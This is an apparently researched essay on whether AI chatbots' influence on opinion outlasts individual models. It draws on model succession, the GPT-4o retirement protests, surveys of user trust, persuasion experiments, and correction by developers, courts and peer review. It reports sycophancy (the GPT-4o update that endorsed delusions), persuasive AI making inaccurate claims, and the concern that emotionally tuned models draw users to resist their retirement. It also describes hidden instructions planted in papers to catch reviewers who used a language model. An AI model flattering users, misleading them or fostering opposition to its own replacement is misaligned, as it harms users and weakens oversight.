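Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 other models took the lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

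The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes these figures as a sign of much fiercer competition. However, much of the recent turnover came from one OpenAI model overtaking another. By Epoch's scores, Google was the only other company to hold the lead for any length of time between August 2025 and June 2026, and it did so for about three weeks. Epoch also counts any increase in the top estimated score as a change of leader. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00, although the confidence interval around each score was more than ten points wide. If Epoch counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would have lasted moderately longer.

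People keep using models that no longer lead, which is a bigger problem for the skeptic. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the top of the index 38 days later. Yet Wu (2026) calculates from OpenAI's records, in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, that GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. The programmer Simon Willison blames ChatGPT's confusing menu of models. He writes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that many users stuck with the default and missed a year of improvements.

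Some later models were replaced sooner. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that GPT-5's main versions left ChatGPT after about six months and GPT-5.1 after about four. But even four months may be long enough to influence people. In the writing experiments, people's attitudes shifted within a single session, so a model could change how a parent thinks about school tests in its first week. Replacing the model soon afterward would protect her only if its framing faded once she stopped hearing it.

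Replacement works best when a developer notices a fault and acts on it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version agreed with users too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update four days later, which stopped the behaviour for everyone at once. A framing that runs through otherwise sensible letters is harder to notice than flattery, so a developer might never remove it.

### What a successor can inherit

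In the formal model by Qiu and colleagues, an assistant's influence can continue after it is replaced because users carry that influence to the new assistant. In each round, the assistant builds its estimate afresh from its own observations and its users' latest reports. A developer could therefore install a new assistant every round without changing the outcome, as long as each one had the same observations and learned from users in the same way.

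Replacement would help only if it made users wary enough to bring the loop strength below 1. The old influence would then gradually fade.

Real developers also pass material from one model to the next. Some of it travels through the public web, as when text about Microsoft's Sydney chatbot reached the training data of later models. Developers also deliberately train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. In distillation, for example, a new model learns to imitate an existing model's answers. Suppose a developer asks its old assistant for 1,000 letters to school boards, and 900 of them use the accountability framing. A successor trained on these letters will probably favour the framing too. Removing letters with errors or clumsy sentences may not prevent this, because a slanted letter can be accurate and well written.

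A replaced model can also influence its successors through users' preferences, because developers train models to give answers that people rate highly. People who are used to the old assistant may prefer answers that resemble its own. OpenAI (2026) describes something similar, saying that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. This is good evidence that a model's style can survive through its users. Opinions could survive the same way if people who have come to see tests as a matter of accountability give higher ratings to letters that share that view, but OpenAI's account concerns only warmth, creativity and customisation.

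Written guidelines also outlast individual models. OpenAI publishes its guidelines for model behavior as the Model Spec, which it revised three times between September and December 2025. Either a slant in the guidelines or a correction to them could affect every model that follows them. The October revision, for instance, discouraged language that could make users emotionally reliant on the assistant. Outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them, which is much harder to do with a bias hidden in training data.

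A parent's old conversations can also carry the framing over to a new model. When OpenAI retires a model from ChatGPT, existing conversations continue with its successor, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. If she reopens last month's draft letter and asks for a stronger ending, the new model starts from text that already treats tests as a question of accountability. It may keep that framing because she asked it to change only the ending.

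It would be hard to tell how much of a slant comes through these routes, because two successive versions might share a slant that both learned from the same newspapers. A convincing test would be to train two successors that differ only in whether their data includes the old model's outputs, then compare how they write about contested issues. Few people outside the AI companies could afford to run that test with a leading model.

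### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for indirect signs of inheritance in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models. The conversations took place over about a year on a website that mirrored ChatGPT. If each new version learns from people influenced by earlier versions, the range of ideas in users' messages might start to narrow faster when a new version arrives.

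To measure that range, the researchers used a language model to extract concepts from the conversations and an algorithm to arrange them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden. The diversity score depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be. "Standardised tests" and "school funding" would probably share a small branch, while "standardised tests" and "baptism" might share only the trunk. A score of 1 means all the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical. If every pair in a tree of a million concepts shared a branch of 1,000, the score would be 0.5.

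The score is very sensitive to repetition. If one concept in that tree makes up 10% of all mentions and the concepts are otherwise unrelated, about 1% of random pairs will be identical, which lowers the score from 1 to about 0.33. A war or an election that many people ask about could therefore lower diversity sharply without any AI influence.

Qiu and colleagues tested three dates on which the website switched versions, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. The trend in value-laden diversity turned downward at all three. But over the whole period, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

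Both findings can be true because the test compares slopes. If diversity rose by 0.02 a month before a switch and by 0.01 a month after it, the slope would have fallen even though ideas were still becoming more varied. The method, a regression kink design, fits one curve to the data before the switch and another to the data after it, then checks whether the slope changes abruptly where they meet. Most other influences, such as the growing popularity of chatbots, change gradually and shouldn't cause an abrupt change in slope on the day of the switch. Launch publicity is a less likely explanation because the website usually switched versions some time after OpenAI released them.

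But a new version changes many things at once. If it refused more political questions, or was much better at one kind of task, people would quickly change what they asked about. Value-laden diversity could then fall even if the new version had learned nothing from earlier users. A major news story around the release date could have the same effect.

The mix of users could also have changed at a version switch. To rule this out, Qiu and colleagues separately analyzed the most active 1% of users. They compared each person with themselves and controlled for time, language and other factors. On the main measure, which covered 181 people, diversity fell after version switches with a p-value of 0.07. If switches had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 7% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. The estimated change was negative on all six measures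 the researchers tried, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant, and the weakest had a p-value of 0.98.

Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occur. They also don't know whether OpenAI trained on these conversations, and they assume that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general. Even if diversity really fell, it was measured in what people ask about, which can differ from what they believe. A parent who spends a month asking hard questions about standardised tests would have a low diversity score, even if she was questioning everything the assistant told her.

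The researchers think AI companies are best placed to run a stronger study because they could randomly assign versions to users. Such a study would also need to vary what the versions were trained on. Otherwise it would show that a new version changes people's questions, but not that a feedback loop causes the change.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o shows what can happen when a developer tries to replace a model that people are attached to. The table is based on OpenAI's pages, with some details from Wu and Willison.

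| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, and OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a notice period |
| 8 August 2025 | After protests, chief executive Sam Altman says GPT-4o will return for subscribers to the Plus plan |
| 12 August 2025 | Altman says all paying users have GPT-4o again and promises "plenty of notice" before any retirement |
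| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will retire GPT-4o in two weeks |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, except in some organisations' custom assistants |
| 3 April 2026 | OpenAI ends that last exception |

Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API after these dates, but on 17 February OpenAI removed the version that matched the latest one in ChatGPT.

The protest therefore gave paying users about six more months. People objected again before the final retirement, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for *Fortune*, but this time OpenAI went ahead, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates how many people wanted the model, because only paying subscribers could select it, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes. If one user in twenty paid, for instance, 0.1% of all users would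 be 2% of those who had the choice. Subscribers who chose GPT-4o also weren't guaranteed to get it, because the system could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model partway through, as the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025.

Two studies examined what the protesters wrote on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. About 6% did both, and most posts fitted none of the study's categories. Lai argues that the way OpenAI took away the choice of model helped turn private grievances into a campaign about users' rights, although the study can show only that the two kinds of complaint went together.

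Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 posts in several languages. Among other reasons, people wanted to keep GPT-4o because of the value they had built up through long use and because they doubted the replacements were good enough. Wu concluded that, for users, a new version didn't necessarily replace the old one.

These posts come from people who cared enough to protest, and anyone who moved happily to GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Some people may also have exaggerated their grief for a public audience. But the attachment extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and wanted the earlier model back.

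People may also misjudge how a model changes between versions. Many protesters called GPT-4o's successors cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims across generations of GPT models and, as its title indicates, reached a different conclusion. If people can't reliably tell how a model's manner has changed, they will probably also struggle to tell whether it has kept its predecessor's slant.

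The same paper cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Replacement would then do less to limit AI influence, because the models with the most influence over their users would also be the hardest to retire. A small, vocal group did delay GPT-4o's removal, which gives the warning some support. But the delay was short and applied only to paying users, and OpenAI still retired the model.

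None of this shows that GPT-4o entrenched any belief. The protesters wrote about its warmth, its creativity and their right to choose, and neither study measured whether their views on politics or anything else had come from the model. A person can easily be attached to a model without sharing its beliefs, or the reverse. One parent might miss GPT-4o badly without having taken any opinions from it. Another might move to GPT-5 without noticing and keep the view of school tests she learned from GPT-4o.

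The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025 would have been a rare chance to test whether a model's influence outlasts it. Researchers could have asked users and non-users about contested issues while GPT-4o was still the default, and again several months after it was gone. Issues that GPT-5 framed differently would have been the most informative.

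## Do users discount what AI tells them?

Many people say they are skeptical of what AI tells them. In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, as Press Gazette reported, only a fifth of people worldwide said they trusted answers from AI chatbots. If people act on that skepticism, it could limit the influence of any assistant, including a rival, a new model or the only one on the market.

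### Distrust, discounting and checking

If the parent tells a pollster that she doesn't trust AI, that is stated distrust. If she gives the assistant's view of school tests less weight than she would give an equally confident friend's, she is discounting it. If she looks up the district's results to see whether the assistant has them right, she is checking.

In the formal model by Qiu and colleagues, trust is the share of the assistant's claimed precision that users count, so discounting lowers it directly. Checking lowers trust if the parent finds a mistake and is warier next time, but can raise it if the assistant turns out to be right. The formula doesn't include what she tells a pollster, so if she says she distrusts AI but accepts everything in its letter, the loop is as strong as if she had praised AI.

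Stated distrust can still weaken the loop by keeping people away from AI, because loop strength also depends on the number of users. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. Among adults more concerned than excited about AI, 21% used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited. If both groups trusted the answers equally, the loop would be about a third as strong among concerned people as among the same number of excited people. But the survey can't establish that concern keeps people away, since some may have stopped worrying after they found chatbots useful.

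### What people say and what they check

Distrust of the AI industry is a poor guide to whether people believe an AI's answers. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in which 49% used chatbots, 40% expected AI to harm society, and 59% did not trust companies to manage it responsibly. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. A parent can object to how AI companies handle her data and still believe what their assistants tell her about tests.

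Three surveys asked more directly about trust and checking. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, and some of the questions were about AI-written answers in search results. The *Digital News Report 2026* covers people who get news from chatbots, and The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives some of its figures. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) presents a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG of over 48,000 people in 47 countries.

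| Survey | Stated trust | Reported checking |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, people who saw AI search answers | 50% trust them | 33% always or often click the links, 37% sometimes, 28% rarely or never |
| Digital News Report 2026, people who use chatbots for news | 44% trust AI-generated news | 42% always or often click through to the sources |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 46% are willing to trust AI | 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy |

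The 44% figure is more relevant to the feedback loop than the worldwide figure of a fifth, because the formula includes only users' trust and the worldwide figure also covers people who never use chatbots. Users are much more trusting than the public as a whole.

The Decoder also reports that 4% regularly click through to sources. That is a share of all respondents, most of whom don't get news from chatbots, as Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the Digital News Report, explains in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). About 10% of respondents get news from chatbots in a given week, so the 4% is roughly 40% of users, close to the 42% in the table. Reading it as 4% of users makes them look far more careless than they claim to be.

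Some people in the third survey seem to rely on AI without trusting it. If the survey's two figures covered the same people, at least 20% would be using unchecked output from systems they weren't willing to trust (66% minus 46%). But the groups may differ, since only people who use AI can rely on it. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper that lists both figures, also reports that 56% say they have made mistakes in their work because of AI. At least some of these mistakes probably came from over-reliance, meaning that people accepted output they would have rejected after adequate checking.

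All these figures are self-reported, and some people will exaggerate how often they check because it sounds responsible. The parent may also click a link just to get more detail, not to check the answer, and the assistant chose which links to show her. She could also check an answer without clicking anything, by asking a teacher. The share who click varies between surveys. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a UK study by the polling company Ipsos in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through. Ipsos did the study for a publishers' association, which has an interest in showing that chatbots keep readers away from its members' websites.

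### Does it help to know that AI wrote it?

If people discount AI, a message should persuade them less when they know that AI wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

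Support for the policies rose by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Almost 95% of the people in the AI group believed that AI had written the message, so few had missed or doubted the label. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. At the lower end of that interval, the label would have reduced the persuasive effect by a little under a fifth. If users' trust fell by the same proportion, labels would stop the feedback loop from amplifying itself only where the loop strength was below about 1.2 without them.

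Older people were a partial exception, responding about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, although according to the paper's abstract the results held regardless of age. Readers also had little reason to be skeptical, because the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, called the AI an expert, and picked policies on which few people had firm views. They measured opinions only once after the message, in the same session.

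Other experiments have found that people give lower ratings to arguments or their source when told that the source is AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. In another, people rated the source as less competent when they learned it was AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice. These findings conflict less with Gallegos and colleagues than they appear to, because someone can call an argument unconvincing and still move towards its conclusion. A low rating may therefore be another form of stated distrust.

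Labelling a message as AI-written gives readers no reason to think it is wrong. Warnings about possible errors have more effect. In the follow-up to Vicente and Matute's medical task, they made people less likely to copy a biased AI's mistakes. People can therefore discount AI when they have a specific reason to, but a warning about tissue samples wouldn't help a parent recognise a slanted account of school tests.

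### Persuasion in conversation

Most people use AI through conversation, where it is more persuasive than in a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. In the average condition, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to that position than people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

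The models persuaded best when the researchers told them to supply plenty of facts and evidence, but this often made their claims less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. If participants had been good at discounting doubtful claims, the drop in accuracy should have made the model less persuasive.

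A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In the first two experiments, the AI shifted opinions on UK policies by 13.9 points relative to that group. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points. After about eight hours of coaching based on the AI that had outperformed them, the debaters reached 9.7.

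The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI's messages to roughly the length and speed of the debaters'. At its normal speed, the AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, three times as many as the slowed version, so the number of claims seems to explain much of its success.

Participants were poor at spotting which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. This suggests that users may not notice when an assistant misleads them. However, participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, so the contest didn't measure how much they would discount claims they knew came from one. Gallegos and colleagues' results suggest that telling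 them would have made little difference, but nobody has shown this for long conversations with the models in the contest.

### How long the change lasts

For single conversations, the few studies that measured opinions again after weeks or months largely support Simon and Altay's claim that persuasion rarely lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had the shortest delay, about two weeks, and only 47 people at follow-up.

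| Study | What the AI had changed | Delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brief chatbot interactions* | Moral judgements | 14 to 16 days | An effect was still present |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Views on political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
| Experiment cited by Tomašev and colleagues | Belief in conspiracy theories | At least 2 months | An average reduction of 20% in belief |
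| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Views on UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% of the effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations to Save the Children | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

In the contest with human persuaders, 2,782 people rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so between 3% and 26% of the original effect might have survived. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but their main results held when they adjusted for people who didn't return.

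In the donation experiment, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. When the researchers offered a new bonus months later, they could detect neither effect.

The fading also seems to slow over time. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, far less than the 14% in the longest follow-up. The comparison is rough because the 40% and 14% figures come from different models and issues, but it suggests that most of a conversation's effect wears off within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

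Even the part that lasts isn't necessarily entrenched, because the researchers didn't test whether it would survive strong evidence on the other side.

### What daily use might add

An effect that fades can still matter if repeated exposure renews it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI every day.

To see why frequency matters, suppose the parent's view of school tests is 50 points from the view her assistant's answers support. Each conversation about tests closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the first moves her 10 points. Between conversations her view drifts back, and after a month without one, 40% of the shift would remain. Once these two effects balance, her total shift would be as follows.

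| Conversations about tests | Shift just after a conversation | Shift just before the next |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | 15 points | 6 points |
| One a week | 28 points | 23 points |
| One a day | 45 points | 43 points |

With daily conversations, the parent ends up close to the assistant's view, even though each conversation's effect fades as quickly as in the monthly case. The example probably exaggerates the build-up, because the same argument should become less persuasive with repetition and few people discuss school tests every day. But people could encounter an assistant's framing of the tests more often than they discuss them, for example in summaries of school emails or answers about homework.

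If the parent stopped using the assistant, her shift would fall from 45 points to 18 within a month. Influence that needs constant renewal isn't entrenched, but it could last as long as people keep using the assistant. During that time, the next model could pick up the same view from training on what they write.

Very few experiments have tested whether the effects of repeated conversations on one subject build up in this way. Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future work. *Talk2AI* (2026) observes that research has often measured attitudes right after a single exposure. A one-session study takes minutes, but for a longer one, researchers have to bring the same people back for weeks and find a comparison group that isn't already using AI. *Talk2AI* provides a dataset in which each participant discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same model over four weeks.

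Other long studies look mainly at how people feel about AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. One main measure was how much they preferred AI to people for advice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that sharing emotions with an AI just once made people more likely to choose AI over a person next time. Participants made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the researchers then worked with OpenAI on a month-long experiment to see whether the preference would last.

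In *Tailored to you*, participants rated the chatbot as more competent and useful with each session. They also felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. This happened in every group, whether or not the chatbot was personalised. If people discount an assistant's claims less when they see it as competent, daily use would both renew its influence and raise their trust in it. Skepticism would then be weakest among the people with the most exposure. The study measured perceptions, though, and didn't establish that people discounted the chatbot's claims less.

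### Where skepticism fails

People can't discount an influence they don't notice, and most participants in the autocomplete experiments didn't notice any. Something similar may be happening with vocabulary. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an analysis of 740,000 hours of talks, podcasts and other recordings, which found that after ChatGPT appeared, people began to use words that AI overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous". The researchers think people imitate these words unconsciously. Adopting a word is very different from adopting a belief, but people can pick up an assistant's way of describing school tests without trusting the assistant.

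Users also need something to check an answer against. The parent can look up whether scores in her district rose last year, but there is no official figure for whether accountability matters more than teaching time. In the Reuters Institute's survey, many people said they verified AI answers about politics and health. Verifying probably catches some factual mistakes, but not a slant in an answer whose facts are all correct.

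Even when claims are checkable, users may face too many of them. A typical conversation with the AI persuader lasted about 14 minutes and contained 37 claims, which would take over an hour to check at two minutes each.

High accuracy creates a different problem because it makes trust reasonable. Suppose 99% of an assistant's answers are correct and a user checks one in twenty. She will find a mistake about once in every 2,000 answers, or every 200 days if she asks ten questions a day. Most sensible people would stop checking. Users already seem satisfied. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 95% of people who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful. But an assistant that earns trust by explaining lab results correctly can sound just as confident about a contested policy, and its accuracy on lab results doesn't show that it is right about the policy.

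Personalization has a weaker effect on persuasion than many people fear. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models had short conversations with participants. Those given information such as the participant's initial view, age and politics were only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no personalization method added more than one point. An assistant that has remembered its user for two years might be more persuasive, but nobody in these studies tested one.

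Personalization could do more harm by making skepticism seem unnecessary. If the assistant learns that the parent favours accountability and writes accordingly, she sees nothing to object to. Tomašev and colleagues describe this trust trap. The 2024 review also covers experiments in which messages matched to the reader's personality lost little of their appeal when people learned that AI had written them.

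### When trust is the better policy

An optimist could reply that people reject much of what AI tells them. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment on faces, people usually kept their own answer when the biased AI disagreed. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, about half of those who opposed a policy before talking to the AI persuader still didn't support it afterwards. The experienced forecasters on Metaculus showed no clear sign of absorbing the models' errors. People with firm views or relevant expertise may not need to check every claim to resist a bad one.

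More skepticism isn't always better. The conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories worked because people took the AI's evidence seriously. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI should be compared with whatever it replaces, and much ordinary political advocacy is also selective or misleading. A parent who ignored an accurate assistant and believed a misleading campaign leaflet would be worse informed as a result.

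In the formal model, discounting an assistant's advice can make a user's estimates less accurate. Suppose the parent's own observations about tutoring have a precision of 4, which means her estimate is typically off by half a point. An unbiased assistant with separate evidence has a precision of 40. If she trusts it fully, her typical error falls to about 0.15 points. If she counts only a tenth of its precision, her error is about 0.26 points, which is still better than relying on her own observations alone.

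This argument for trust holds only if the assistant's evidence is independent of hers. If three quarters of its claimed precision comes from repeating what she and her neighbours have already told it, she should count only about a quarter of that precision. She has no practical way to find out how much is repeated, because an assistant can sound equally confident whether it has pooled new evidence or recycled old opinions.

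## Can institutions and regulators correct AI influence in time?

A parent who can't tell that her assistant slants the letters it writes may need someone else to notice. Judges, peer reviewers, regulators and the AI companies' own testers check AI output in some way. To correct AI influence, they must detect the problem, trace it to a model, have the authority to act, and find a remedy that reaches people the model has already influenced.

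Timing makes AI influence harder to correct. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called Collingridge's dilemma: a technology is easy to change while it is new, but its harmful effects become clear only after so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. In an assistant's first year, a school board might have a few dozen letters about standardised tests and no way to separate the assistant's slant from the parents' own views. Ten years later, researchers might have plenty of evidence, but the district's reporting form, staff training and past statistics would all be built around accountability.

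Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse. By that standard, a chatbot should be fairly easy to control, since its developer can replace it for everyone within a day or two.

### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering update

OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update that made the model agree with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, internal monitoring and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

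OpenAI had missed the problem before launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. It later concluded that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed, because such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The user trial had the same weakness as the training, since both relied on what people liked.

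The fault was easy to notice after launch. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was endorsing delusions and destructive ideas. The cause was easy to identify because the behaviour had changed within days of an update. OpenAI could also withdraw its own model without anyone's permission.

The remedy was less complete. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company fixed the model and promised better tests, but neither of its statements mentions trying to contact people whose anger or doubts the model had encouraged. Judging by the persuasion experiments, most changes of opinion from a few days' exposure would have faded, but restoring the old version would not undo decisions such as impulsively leaving a job on the model's advice.

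A slow shift that users liked might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Suppose half of the assistant's letters about school tests initially use the accountability framing, and each update raises that share by two percentage points. Testers would need about 9,800 letters from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting one such change at the usual 5% significance level. After five updates the share would be 60%, and about 385 letters each from the newest and original versions would be enough. Developers could therefore detect gradual drift with a fairly small sample if they kept an old version for comparison, but they would have to know which framings to count. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though it had been discussing it for some time.

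OpenAI now says it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. This should help with faults the company recognises, but less with a framing that users enjoy and OpenAI's own staff find reasonable.

### Courts and invented citations

Courts are an outside check on AI, and they have already handled many cases involving AI-invented material. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions worldwide about such material, about 90% of them written that year. The figure comes from a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, which had 1,398 cases by early May 2026. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) reported that it had 2,184 by 10 October. The database has therefore grown by about five cases a day in 2026, both before and after May.

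Invented citations are easy to detect because opposing lawyers can check whether the cases exist and have every reason to do so. Courts also have little need to attribute the error to a model, because whoever signs a document is responsible for it. Most recent entries in Charlotin's database don't name the AI tool, and in many of them the use of AI is inferred from the invented material. Judges have struck out filings, ordered extra training, and imposed penalties that ranged from $1,000 to $17,200 in recent US cases, although many people who represented themselves got only a warning.

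A court, unlike OpenAI, can sometimes undo the effects of the error. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist. In May, Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in a case where, according to the database, both the prosecutor and the judge relied on invented material.

Those two cases also show a weakness, because the errors had got past people whose job was to decide impartially. Better tools may not solve this. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, but it also cites research in which specialist legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. A lawyer who uses one AI tool to check another may therefore miss the mistake.

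A slanted brief would pass all these checks. If assistants tended to suggest the same line of real precedents, all the citations would be genuine and the database would have nothing to record. The opposing lawyer would still argue the other side, a protection the school board's letters don't have. But that protection weakens if both lawyers' assistants leave out the same cases.

### When peer reviewers use the same models

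Scientists rely on several reviewers per paper because independent people are unlikely to make the same mistake. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, analysed the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. It classified 21% of them (15,899 reviews) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram benefits from publicity about AI text, but its software didn't label any fully human review from 2022 as fully AI-generated. ICLR requires reviewers who use a language model to disclose it and take responsibility for what it writes.

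*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested two stricter policies at ICML 2026, another major conference, which received 24,661 papers. One banned language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The researchers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of the two policies.

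Pangram's software estimated that, in a sample of reviews, 52.2% of those for papers under the ban were human-written, compared with 37.0% of those for other papers. It classified the rest as AI-generated or mixed. Some of those reviewers had probably only polished their wording with AI, which detectors often mistake for AI writing.

To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organisers also hid instructions in each paper that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. This method caught 398 reviewers who had submitted papers of their own, and the conference rejected 497 of those submissions. But it flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway.

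ICML papers get about four reviews each. If AI involvement were spread at random, about one paper in six would have AI involved in all four reviews under the looser policy (0.63⁴ ≈ 0.16), and one in twenty under the ban. When reviewers also let the model judge the paper, the four reviews may amount to little more than one opinion, since even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

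The policies made almost no difference to the outcome. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers that the researchers had randomly moved to the ban and 26.5% of those that stayed under the looser policy, and average scores were nearly identical. This is good news, but the experiment compared policies, and most reviewers apparently did the same thing under either one. Among those assigned at random, the ban raised the share of human-written reviews by only about 13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores extends about 0.07 points in each direction, on a scale from 1 to 6. If the policy affected scores only by changing that 13% of reviews, the experiment cannot rule out that AI moved the scores in those reviews by about half a point. Average scores also would not reveal whether AI led reviewers to favour one kind of paper over another, because some authors'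 gains would offset others' losses.

AI can also improve review. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews noticed a deliberately inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has used language models to look for errors. A school board could reasonably let AI check the arithmetic in a report on tests, but it would still need someone who hadn't read the AI's assessment to ask whether the report had measured the right things.

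### What the law covers in December 2026

Professions mostly regulate their own members' use of AI, so it is up to developers or regulators to change the models themselves. Most of the main legal measures in Europe and the United States do not target gradual influence on opinion.

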